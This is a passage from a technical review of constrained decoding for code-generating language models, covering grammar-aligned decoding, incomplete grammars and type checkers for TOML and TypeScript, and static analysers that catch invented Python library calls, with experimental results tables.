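Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. Both can begin a valid program, so the mask removes neither. Suppose also that, without a mask, the model would go on to complete a valid program 1% of the time after A and every time after B. The total probability of valid programs is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for those that begin with A and 0.1 for those that begin with B, so A begins only about 8% (0.009/0.109) of the valid programs that the model would write without a mask. With the mask,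 the model still picks A 90% of the time, and the mask then has to force it into one of the few endings that the grammar allows, which together have a probability of only 1%.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts `00000` and all five-digit strings that begin with 1. Only 30% of the strings now ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only more zeros.

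Letting the model write freely and discarding everything invalid would give the right proportions. This would take about nine attempts per valid program in the example with A and B, and about 250 with the SQLite test scripts of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues set out to produce only valid programs, in the same proportions as if the model had written freely and someone had discarded the invalid ones. To do this, the decoder must draw each token with the probability

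$$Q(t\mid s)=\frac{P(t\mid s)\,c(st)}{\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,c(su)}$$

Here $c(st)$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely after $st$, produces a valid program. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. In the example, it is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Ordinary masking amounts to replacing every value above zero with 1.

Nobody can compute $c$ exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates $c$ from repeated attempts. It begins with ordinary masking, so every valid prefix starts with an estimate of 1. After each attempt, it works backward through the program, subtracting the probability of the tokens that the grammar ruled out, and uses the new estimates in the next attempt.

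Suppose ending the program is the only valid option after A, and the model gives it a probability of 1%. The first attempt that goes through A lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, and from then on the algorithm picks A only 8% of the time. Real programs have far more branches, and the algorithm corrects its estimates only for the ones it has visited. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates are never too low and approach the true values as the number of attempts grows.

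Experiments comparing ASAp with ordinary masking on Mistral-7B gave mixed results. Each method produced 2,000 samples per problem, and most problems called for a small program that met a formal specification. On one string-processing problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because ASAp was still far from the right probabilities after 2,000 samples, while the bias of masking happened to favour a good answer. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems. Even with exact probabilities, the decoder would only sample valid programs in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them, which helps if the model tends to give correct programs higher probability.

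ASAp can also be extremely slow. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that when most of what a model writes is invalid, ASAp may do little better than discarding invalid outputs and retrying, because the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues ran ASAp with a full grammar for SQL, the standard database language, and one sample took about 84 minutes.

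Their own method, SHIM, estimates $c$ with a small model trained once per grammar on 1,000 texts that the language model wrote without a mask, each labelled as valid or invalid. The small model learns to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current state and the candidate token. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the guarantee still holds. Özgü and colleagues tested a simple version on 14 small grammars for bit operations. It came closer to the right probabilities than masking did on 12 of them, and took 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. They measured only the probabilities, so it is unclear whether more of the programs were correct.

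*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself, using reinforcement learning with the mask on, so that the model learns to choose well among the tokens the mask allows. On two language-analysis tasks, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way did better in a single attempt than correction methods that drew ten samples.

### The effect of one forbidden space

If the grammar is incomplete, the mask also removes tokens that would have led to a valid program. For example, SynCode's Python grammar leaves out lambda functions (short functions without a name), so a model that would normally use one has to generate different code.

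Biagiola and colleagues measured how much such gaps matter in TOML, the language of Rust's `Cargo.toml` configuration files. They gave three models 100 tasks, each describing the required data, and ran every task ten times. Each run had a limit of 512 tokens and 60 seconds. One grammar covered all of TOML's syntax, and each of the others left out one optional feature. The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference solution. Differences in spacing evidently did not count, since files without optional spaces could still match.

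| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most because that model made the most syntax errors. The grammar reduced its share of invalid files from 41% to 13%. The largest model had almost nothing to gain, since only 0.2% of its files were invalid without a grammar, excluding runs that hit the time limit.

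Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm, but forbidding the space before the equals sign cut the largest model's score to 1.9%. `port = 80` and `port= 80` mean the same thing in TOML, so the restricted grammar could still express every file. However, the model had learned from files that mostly include the space. Without it, 86.5% of runs reached the time limit and another 10.6% reached the token limit. The score was low because nearly all runs were cut off, not because the model wrote complete files with wrong contents. Some runs might have finished with more time, but any stuck in a loop would not have.

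The same rule lowered the 32B model's score by less than 2 points, so the damage did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. For the other two models, forbidding only the space before `=` did more damage than forbidding all optional spaces. This may be because people often write `port=80` but hardly ever `port= 80`, though the experiment did not test that explanation. A small gap in a grammar can outweigh all its benefits, and it is hard to predict which gaps will matter. Biagiola and colleagues saw similar losses with an incomplete type checker for TypeScript.

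Even the complete grammar allowed some invalid files. TOML does not allow a file to define the same key twice, but the grammar has no rule against it. Without a grammar, 102 of the 32B model's 1,000 files were invalid, 66 of them because of duplicate keys. With the complete grammar, every run finished but 66 files were still invalid, so these errors were probably all or nearly all duplicate keys.

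### Names that fit the grammar

The grammars in these systems are context-free, meaning each rule applies the same way regardless of the surrounding text. Such a grammar can require a closing bracket for every opening one, but it cannot in general require a key to differ from all earlier keys or a name to match a declaration elsewhere in the program.

A Python grammar defines a name as a string of letters, digits and underscores that does not begin with a digit. Both `get` and `get_json` fit this definition, so a mask based on the grammar would let a model write the invented call `requests.get_json(url)`. A perfect grammar would also have prevented few of the compile errors in the TypeScript experiments of Mündler and colleagues, because nearly all of them were type errors.

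A grammar can rule out invented names if it lists all the real ones. Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a small formula language that has only four functions. They asked LLaMA-7B for the area of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2.27. Without a mask, the model used `math_area` and `math_side`, which do not exist. With the mask, it could not add `_area` after `math`, so it used its next valid choice, `_sqrt`, and wrote a correct formula.

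This works because the four functions are always available. In an ordinary program, the available names change as the code declares new variables and imports new libraries. A grammar built from a library's documentation that only lists its functions would still allow a real method on the wrong object, such as `setStreamType` on Android's newer audio class. To reject that call, the checker has to determine the type of the object before the dot.

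## Using a type system to reject tokens: the TypeScript experiments

When a programmer types a variable's name and a dot, a code editor works out the variable's type and lists its fields and methods. Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, used that list to restrict the model, so that after a dot it can only write a name from the list. Later systems apply the same idea to most of a programming language's type rules. This can remove more than half of the compile errors, but an incomplete type checker can also make a model solve fewer problems.

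### Choosing among the members that exist

Agrawal and colleagues' method, monitor-guided decoding, adds a small program called a monitor to ordinary decoding. The monitor stays inactive until the code ends with an object and a dot. It then takes these steps:

1. It requests the names of the object's members from a static analyser. The analyser reads the whole project, including its libraries and any files that the build generates, which together would rarely fit into a prompt.
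2. It rules out every token that does not match the start of a member's name. A token may also finish a name and go on with a character that cannot be part of one, such as an opening bracket.
3. After each token, it drops the names that no longer match.
4. When the name is complete, it becomes inactive until the next dot.

Suppose an object's only members are `getName`, `getNode` and `close`. The model can start a member name with `get` but not with `host`, and after `get` it can only continue toward `Name` or `Node`.

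In one test case, the model had to use a Java class, `ServerNode.Builder`, that the project defined in another file. Both SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 called `host` and `port`, which the class does not have. With the monitor, SantaCoder used members that exist, and its code matched the original.

For the full experiment, Agrawal and colleagues collected 100 Java projects that became public after the models' training data ended. They picked 10,538 places immediately after a dot in the code, and each model wrote the rest of the method six times from each one. The table shows the percentage of places where at least one of the six versions compiled as part of the whole project.

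| Model | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| CodeGen 6B | 58.6 | 72.3 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 60.0 | 73.0 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B, with extra context | 71.0 | 80.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 62.7 | 74.3 |

These models are long out of date, but comparing them is still informative. The smallest model with the monitor did better than the largest without it. In the fourth row, the prompt also included the code after the gap and the definitions of related types. The monitor still added 9 percentage points, so it did more than make up for a poor prompt. It helped most with long, project-specific names, which a model has to generate in several tokens.

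At least a fifth of the places still had no version that compiled, largely because this monitor acts only after a dot. It does not check arguments, return types or undeclared variables. Agrawal and colleagues wrote other monitors, such as ones that enforce the right number of arguments or forbid reading from a file after closing it, but tested them on only ten small examples.

Even after a dot, the method does not guarantee a valid name. The analysers in code editors use heuristics to interpret unfinished code, and they sometimes suggest wrong names or omit right ones. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* points out that the monitor can also accept a long token that starts with a valid name but ends with something invalid.

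### Following types through unfinished code

Mündler and colleagues extended the check from names after a dot to nearly everything a type checker covers, because nearly all the compile errors in their TypeScript samples were type errors. The checker has to reject a token if no continuation would give a well-typed program.

The checker is an automaton, which reads text one character at a time and moves from state to state. Each state records the current position in the grammar, the names declared so far with their types, and the return type of the surrounding function. If the text is ambiguous, the automaton keeps several states at once. It accepts a complete program if at least one of its current states is an accepting state.

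For constrained decoding, the automaton also needs what Mündler and colleagues call the prefix property: every state it can reach must lead to an accepting state by some continuation. Write $\gamma(I,s)$ for the states that the automaton reaches from its initial states $I$ by reading $s$, and $F$ for the accepting states. Then the property is

$$\text{for every } q\in\gamma(I,s)\text{ there is an } s'\text{ such that }\gamma(q,s')\cap F\neq\emptyset$$

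If the automaton has no dead ends, the decoder can accept a token whenever at least one state is left after reading it. The hard part is building such an automaton.

In the earlier example, `parseInt(num`, the program has declared `num` as a number, but `parseInt` requires a string. A checker that compared the two types immediately would wrongly reject `num`, because the model could still convert the number to a string. The automaton therefore checks in two stages whether any continuation does so.

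It first lists the types the expression could have if the model finished the current name and then stopped. If a program had declared `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, both types would be possible after `x`, but only a string after `xy`. In the example, the only possible type is number.

The second stage searches for a path from that type to the required one. Each type is a point in a graph, and each operation that can follow an expression is an arrow to the type of the result. The member `.toString` leads from `number` to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, so the search succeeds and `num` can stay.

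The same search determines what may come next. The automaton rejects `, 10)` because it would end the argument while it is still a number. It also rejects `()`, because a number is not a function. It allows a dot followed by `toString`, which is how CodeLlama 34B completed the call under the constraint.

Every arrow stands for an operation the language allows, and simple values such as `0` or `""` can fill any arguments. A path therefore always corresponds to code the model could write, which makes the search sound.

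The search could go on forever, because every TypeScript value has a `valueOf` method, which is itself a function with its own `valueOf`, and the types keep getting more complex. Mündler and colleagues therefore skip function types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type that the search has not yet seen. This makes the search finite but incomplete, so it can miss a path and reject a well-typed expression.

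Their proof of soundness covers a small language with numbers, strings, booleans, functions and `if` statements. They then extended the checker to a much larger part of TypeScript, including arrays, loops and maps, and compared its behaviour with the official compiler's on about 400 tests. The extended checker has about 11,000 lines of Python, while the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines. The checker does not support user-defined classes, enums, most imports or calls to functions defined later in the program.

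### Results on three tasks

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The models wrote functions from a description (synthesis), translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that had failed to compile, with the compiler's message in the prompt. The table shows the HumanEval results with and without the type checker. For synthesis, each model wrote 636 programs, four per problem.

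| Model | Synthesis: programs that did not compile | Translation: passed (%) | Repair: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 50.2 → 53.9 | 11.6 → 20.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 → 13 | 73.7 → 78.3 | 24.0 → 34.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 → 2 | 86.6 → 87.7 | 38.4 → 41.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 → 5 | 88.7 → 90.1 | 47.6 → 50.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 58.6 → 63.5 | 17.5 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 92.1 → 93.9 | 65.4 → 71.2 |

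In synthesis and translation, the checker removed more than half of the compile errors on average. A perfect grammar would have removed only about 5% to 9% of those errors, a figure Mündler and colleagues calculated by assuming that every program with a syntax error would then compile.

The number of correct programs rose much less, by a relative 3.5% to 5.5% on average across the models, depending on the task and benchmark. The increase could not have been large, because most programs already compiled. Repair improved by 37% in relative terms, partly because the weaker models started from very low scores.

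A program that newly compiles is useful only if the model can also solve the problem. In HumanEval synthesis, the checker made 15 more of Qwen2.5's programs compile, and about 14 more passed the tests. For Gemma 2 2B, 59 more programs compiled but only about seven more passed.

Some corrections were small. In Python, `s.split()` splits a text into words, but TypeScript requires an argument, and the checker led Gemma 2 2B to write `s.split(' ')` instead. Others made the model add missing code. To find the largest divisor of a number, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote the equivalent of this function:

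```typescript
function largestDivisor(num: number): number {
  for (let d = num - 1; d > 0; d--) {
    if (num % d === 0) return d;
  }
}
```

If `num` is negative, the loop never runs and the function would return nothing, although its signature declares a number as the return type. The automaton does not let a function end until every path through it returns a value of the right type. The model therefore could not write the closing brace right after the loop, and it added `return 1;` first.

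The checker increased the median time per problem by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. In 99.4% of cases with Gemma 2 2B, the checker accepted the first token that the decoder drew.

The remaining compile errors came from programs the model did not finish within 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. In one of them, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number. The checker prevented this, so the model wrote `.toString()` instead, which was valid but did not lead back to a sensible solution. The model then kept adding string operations to the same line until it ran out of tokens.

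### The retest in 2026

Biagiola and colleagues reran the same checker with the same six models. They used three temperatures and ten runs per problem, which produced about 104,000 programs. They ran only the weakest and strongest models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, on MBPP as well.

Unconstrained decoding produced more correct programs for every model, benchmark and temperature. The difference was statistically significant except for Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval at temperature 1.0. The table shows the HumanEval percentages at temperature 0.1, without and with the type checker. The last column shows how often constrained runs reached the token or time limit, which almost never happened without the checker.

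| Model | Passed the tests | Compiled | Reached a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 → 32.0 | 91.8 → 90.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 50.5 | 92.6 → 92.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 67.6 | 98.3 → 94.6 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 → 68.0 | 98.3 → 95.6 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 → 46.5 | 92.6 → 94.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 → 72.3 | 98.1 → 90.9 | 3.5 |

Even the share of programs that compiled fell for four of the six models. The checker did raise that share for weaker models at higher temperatures, where they make more mistakes. At temperature 1.0, the share rose from 83.3% to 87.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 85.5% to 92.0% for CodeLlama 34B.

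Qwen2.5 lost the most, 10 percentage points, and unfinished programs explain only about a third of that loss. At least another 5.6% of its runs ended within the limits but did not compile. Crashes in the checking software probably caused most of these failures. Biagiola and colleagues mention such crashes and report that, apart from timeouts, only 0.69% of constrained programs were invalid. The share of Qwen2.5's programs that compiled but failed the tests also rose, from about 16% to 19%.

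### How `isPalindrome` became `isNaN`

Biagiola and colleagues say the main cause is that the type checker rejects too many valid programs. In their test, it rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and the official compiler had accepted.

One of these programs counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. A palindrome is a number such as 121 that reads the same in both directions. A simplified version with the same structure is:

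```typescript
function countPalindromes(limit: number): [number, number] {
  let even = 0, odd = 0;
  for (let k = 1; k <= limit; k++) {
    if (isPalindrome(k)) {
      if (k % 2 === 0) even++;
      else odd++;
    }
  }
  return [even, odd];
}

function isPalindrome(value: number): boolean {
  const digits = value.toString();
  return digits === digits.split('').reverse().join('');
}
```

The program calls `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this kind of forward reference, and programmers often use it to put the main function first. The checker reads the program from the beginning, so it treats `isPalindrome` as undeclared when it reaches the first call.

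Under the constraint, the model could write `is`, because TypeScript has built-in functions that begin with those letters, but it could not add `Palindrome`. It completed the name as `isNaN`, a function that tests whether a value is "not a number", and later defined a helper called `isN` that the program never calls. The result was well typed but wrong, since `isNaN` returns false for every ordinary number and both counts would stay at zero.

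In other runs, the switch to `isNaN` made the model repeat the same text until it reached a limit. As in the earlier DynamoDB example with `fetch`, the model could not undo the start of a name it had already written, but this time the checker had blocked a correct continuation.

To measure how far the checker pushed the models away from what they would normally write, Biagiola and colleagues computed the average negative log-probability per token:

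$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid x, w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

A higher value means that the model assigns the program a lower probability. At temperature 0.1, the value was clearly higher with the checker on 22% of problems and clearly lower on 2%, averaged over the models and benchmarks. It was highest for programs that reached a limit. On problems that Gemma 2 2B solved correctly both with and without the checker, the values were almost identical. The checker therefore seems to do harm on a minority of problems, where it blocks the solution the model would be most likely to generate, and to make little difference on the rest.

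### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments used the same models and software, and their unconstrained results agree closely. The table compares the HumanEval pass rates at temperature 1.0, the only temperature used in both.

| Model | 2025: unconstrained | 2025: with types | 2026: unconstrained | 2026: with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
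| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

The unconstrained scores differ by less than 3 points for every model. The disagreement is about what the type checker does to them. Most features of the two set-ups cannot explain it, because they are the same or nearly so:

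| Feature | 2025 experiment | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Subset of TypeScript | The same |
| Limits per program | 1,000 tokens, 300 seconds | 1,000 tokens, 300 seconds |
| Measures | Compiles; passes all tests | Compiles; passes all tests |
| Program that exceeds the time limit | Scored as it stands | Counts as failing the tests |
| HumanEval runs per problem | 4 | 10 at each temperature |
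| Program that compiles without constraints | Kept unchanged | Not reused; every constrained run starts afresh |

The treatment of unfinished programs differs slightly, but this matters little because a function that stops halfway would hardly ever pass its tests. The difference in the last row matters more. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without constraints. If the program compiled, they counted it as a result of their method. They used the type checker only to replace programs that had failed to compile.

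A program that does not compile cannot pass any tests, so replacing it cannot lower the score. This procedure would have kept the palindrome program, because it compiled. Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker to every program from the first token, so it could also introduce errors into programs that would otherwise have been correct.

Mündler and colleagues explain that they wanted to emulate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. This is reasonable because a complete checker never rejects a token from a valid program, so with the same random draws, the model would write the same valid program with or without it. Their figures therefore estimate what a checker for the whole language could achieve, while the retest measures the effect of turning on the existing checker.

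Their method also made a second attempt at each failed program, and they did not report what a second attempt without the checker would have achieved. The extra attempt probably explains little of the gain. In all three examples they print in full, the constrained program matches the original up to where the checker first intervened, so it was not a fresh attempt at the whole problem.

The 2025 procedure could also be used in practice, by letting the model write freely and using the type checker only if the result doesn't compile. The checker then couldn't interfere with programs that already compile, such as the palindrome program. The retest suggests that constraining every program with the current checker is a bad choice, at least for these models and problems.

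Neither experiment shows how type constraints would affect code generation in large software projects. The problems ask for short, stand-alone functions, and stronger models already write code that compiles for nearly all of them. Project code is more likely to need the imports and classes that the checker does not support.

### Fitting the model to the checker

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem as one of alignment between three sets. Two of them appeared earlier: $L_T$, the programs that are valid in the target language, and $L_C$, the programs that the checker accepts. The third, $L_M$, contains the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write. They define alignment as the share of all these programs that belong to all three sets:

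$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{|L_M\cap L_C\cap L_T|}{|L_M\cup L_C\cup L_T|}$$

Nobody can count these sets, so the formula is more useful for reasoning than for measurement. It shows that gaps in a checker matter only if they affect programs the model would write. Suppose the target language is Java 25, but the model has learned only Java 8 and the checker accepts only Java 8. The checker is incomplete because it rejects newer features, but this does no harm because the model would never use them.

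Developers can improve the fit between the checker and the model by extending the checker to cover more of the language, as with the complete TOML grammar, or by training the model to avoid what the checker rejects. For TypeScript, which had no complete checker, Biagiola and colleagues tried training the model.

They chose the problems for which the checker had rejected more than 90% of a model's programs, roughly a quarter of each benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote groups of eight programs and each program received a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the tests. The table shows the percentage of programs sampled at temperature 0.1 that passed the tests, before and after training.

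| Model and benchmark | Unconstrained | With the type checker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 → 32.8 | 32.0 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 → 48.5 | 44.9 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 → 82.0 | 72.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 → 80.1 | 70.1 → 76.3 |

Training made the models write more code that the checker accepted, raising the share of accepted programs in unconstrained HumanEval runs from 72% to 92%. Far fewer constrained runs reached a limit. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the share fell from 6.4% to 1.0%.

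For Qwen2.5, this recovered about half of the loss on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP, but unconstrained decoding still did better by about 4 points on both. Gemma 2 2B's constrained and unconstrained scores on HumanEval became almost equal, but only because the unconstrained score fell. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward, which was set to its maximum for well-typed programs even when they did the wrong thing, such as the version with `isNaN`.

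The checker still rejected 8% of HumanEval programs and 12% of MBPP programs generated without constraints after training, and some constrained runs timed out. The evaluation included the problems used in training, so the benefit on new problems may be smaller.

### Guarantees for other languages and properties

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that lets users add their own rules. From an unfinished program, ChopChop builds a finite description of all the syntax trees that the program could still become. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, without details such as spacing. A function called a pruner removes trees that break the rule, and the decoder accepts a token if any trees remain. The pruner for types keeps every well-typed program in a subset of TypeScript with functions, loops and branches. It also keeps some unfinished programs that cannot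 be completed validly, because no checker for this problem can be both sound and complete. ChopChop checks the finished program again before returning it, so every program it returns is well typed, though it may run out of time and return nothing.

Nagy and colleagues selected 72 MBPP problems that programs in the TypeScript subset can solve, and ran three small models on them at five temperatures, for 360 runs per model. They recorded only whether the programs compiled. For CodeLlama 13B, 259 programs compiled without constraints but only 236 with a grammar for the subset, because the grammar also ruled out valid TypeScript. The subset caused the same kind of problem in the retest. With ChopChop's type rules, 319 programs compiled, and with the checker of Mündler and colleagues, which supports more of the language, 347 did. The retest also found that type constraints can help weaker models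 write code that compiles.

ChopChop can also guarantee that a rewritten program is provably equivalent to the original under a given list of algebraic rules. This works for a small language of arithmetic, function calls and named values. Nagy and colleagues asked CodeLlama 7B to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale`. Constrained only by a grammar, the model left out the final `+ start`. The equivalence pruner does not let the program end until it includes that term. The guarantee covers what the program computes, but it requires a correct program to start from.

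*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* describes a system that guarantees more about how programs run, but for a much more restricted language. That language is sLua, a version of the scripting language Lua that requires a stated type for every variable. The system generates new abilities for video game characters during play, so no programmer can check the code first. Scripts can call only the game's own functions, 55 at the start, and the checker enforces their names and types. sLua has no recursive functions, missing values or lists that can grow, and it limits how often a loop can repeat. Under these conditions, the paper proves that every finished script will stop by itself and run without errors in the game.

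The proof does not cover whether a script matches its description, or whether the model will finish writing it. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the only failures were scripts that reached the limit of 1,500 tokens, typically because the model had begun to repeat itself. The checks also slowed generation from about 19 tokens per second to 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the quality of the results. When Qwen could retry after a failure, 33 of the 80 sets of abilities it wrote under the constraint scored 90 or more out of 100. Claude's own unconstrained scripts, also with a retry, reached that score 38 times, though its ratings may have been biased towards its own work.

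## Checking finished Python against its libraries

Python does not check names before a program runs, but a static analyser can catch a call such as `requests.get_json(url)` beforehand by comparing the finished program with a description of the library. Unlike constrained decoding, this needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it works on the output of any model. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that the share of invented library features such tools caught varied widely between benchmarks, and that many of the warnings were about something other than the actual fault.

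### What Mypy and Pyright compare the code with

Mypy and Pyright are type checkers that programmers also use on code they write themselves. To check a call, they need to know which functions the library has, which arguments each one takes and what it returns. Some libraries state this in their own source code. For others the information comes from type stubs, files that list a library's functions and types but leave out the code inside them. A simplified stub for Requests could contain these lines:

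```python
class Response:
    def json(self) -> Any: ...

def get(url: str, timeout: float = ...) -> Response: ...
```

From this, an analyser can work out that `requests.get(url)` returns a `Response` and that a `Response` has a `json` method. It finds no `get_json` method, so it reports an error.

If a library's stubs are missing, Mypy cannot check calls to it. Mypy's documentation gives Requests as an example of a library whose stubs the user may have to install separately. Without them, Mypy reports that they are missing and gives the whole module the type `Any`, which permits every operation. It then accepts `requests.get_json(url)` and anything the program does with the result, because an operation on `Any` gives another `Any`. A user who silences the message about missing stubs gets no other sign that the library is unchecked.

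Stubs can also be out of date. According to mypy's *Using installed packages*, most stubs for third-party libraries are now separate packages with their own version numbers, so a stub can describe a different version of the library from the one the program will use.

According to Pyright's *mypy comparison*, Pyright checks all code by default, while Mypy skips any function without type annotations. Python does not require annotations, so Mypy can skip an entire generated function unless the user changes this default.

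### A grammar built from docstrings

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also built their own checker from docstrings, the short descriptions that Python libraries include with their functions. A script turns a library's docstrings into grammar rules that list its functions, parameters and constants. The researchers spent four hours converting Python's own grammar by hand, and the script generated the library rules in seconds.

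The grammar accepts most text until a library's name or usual abbreviation appears, followed by a dot, such as `np.` for NumPy. The text after `np.` must match one of the NumPy rules. The same grammar can check a finished program or restrict a model during decoding.

This design has an obvious gap. In one generated program, the model imported `CountVectorizer`, a tool for counting words, directly from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and then wrote:

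```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\\W')
```

There is no `punctuation_pattern` argument. The grammar missed it because the line does not contain the library's name. If the grammar did not require the name, it would cause more false alarms, and the decoding software could not track import statements.

The grammar also rejected correct code. It marked `tf.int32`, a number type in the TensorFlow library, as an error because the docstrings did not show where the name belonged.

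### The experiment and its denominators

The programs came from three benchmarks that require libraries and include tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems and covers 7 libraries. ODEX covers 79 libraries, and the researchers used the 550 problems that need an import. BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems and covers 139 libraries. The six models were Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The analysers' limits have probably changed less.

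Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran each program and recorded the first error. They counted four types of Python error as "imaginary features", so their count includes some ordinary type mistakes as well as invented features.

According to their abstract, models used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. The lower figure is for GPT-4 on DS-1000, and the higher is for Granite 3B, a small IBM model, on BigCodeBench. The two figures seem to have different denominators. GPT-4's figure on BigCodeBench is 36.6%, but only 20.4% of its programs failed to run. A nonexistent feature counts only if it causes an error, so 36.6% must be a share of the failures, or about 7.5% of all responses. The same conversion gives BigCodeBench rates of about 6% to 16% of responses for the four models in the main experiment.

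The DS-1000 figures, 8.1% to 11.4%, are probably shares of all responses. If they were shares of failures, they would amount to only about 145 cases, fewer than the 200 the researchers later set out to read by hand. The ODEX figures could be shares of either.

### How many inventions the tools found

Pyright was usually the best of the tools. The table shows the percentage of imaginary features in programs that it flagged.

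| Model | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 85 | 26 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 64 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 71 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39 | 31 | 44 |
| Granite 3B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 30 | 27 |

This is the source of the paper's headline range of 14% to 85%. For errors of all kinds, the paper gives a range of 16% to 70%, although the highest figure in its table is 82%, for Pyright on GPT-4's ODEX programs.

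Mypy flagged at most 10% of the imaginary features on BigCodeBench. This may be because it skips functions without annotations by default, but the researchers do not report whether they changed that setting. The docstring grammar flagged 6% to 20% across all three benchmarks. As a baseline, the researchers asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whether each program would run. It caught 26% to 29% of the imaginary features in the three commercial models' DS-1000 programs, far fewer than Pyright, but it did better than Pyright on the small models' programs. It took about four seconds per program, compared with two and a half for Pyright and one for Mypy.

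### What a warning is worth

The detection rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, because a tool that flagged every program would find every invention. The reported rates imply that Pyright flagged roughly 82% of GPT-4's programs on ODEX. Of the flagged programs, 43% contained an error, but 43% of all GPT-4's ODEX programs failed to run, so a warning did not help predict whether a program would fail. Warnings were more informative on DS-1000, where half of the flagged GPT-4 programs contained an error, compared with 23% of all its programs.

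Many false alarms concern style. The documentation for Pyrefly, another type checker, describes a program that creates an empty list, adds the number 1 and then adds the word "two". Mypy reports the second addition because it infers that the list holds numbers. Pyright reports nothing, and Python runs the code without an error.

For imaginary features alone, the paper reports that nearly every warning was correct. That figure seems to count only programs already known to contain an imaginary feature, which would rule out false alarms. The researchers' own reading of a sample of programs is more useful. For about 200 imaginary features from each benchmark, they checked whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the warning was about the real fault, and whether a better static tool could have found it. The table gives percentages of each sample.

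| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

On ODEX, only about one in five of these warnings pointed to the real fault. The rest flagged code that was wrong for a different reason, so they would not help a programmer or a model fix it.

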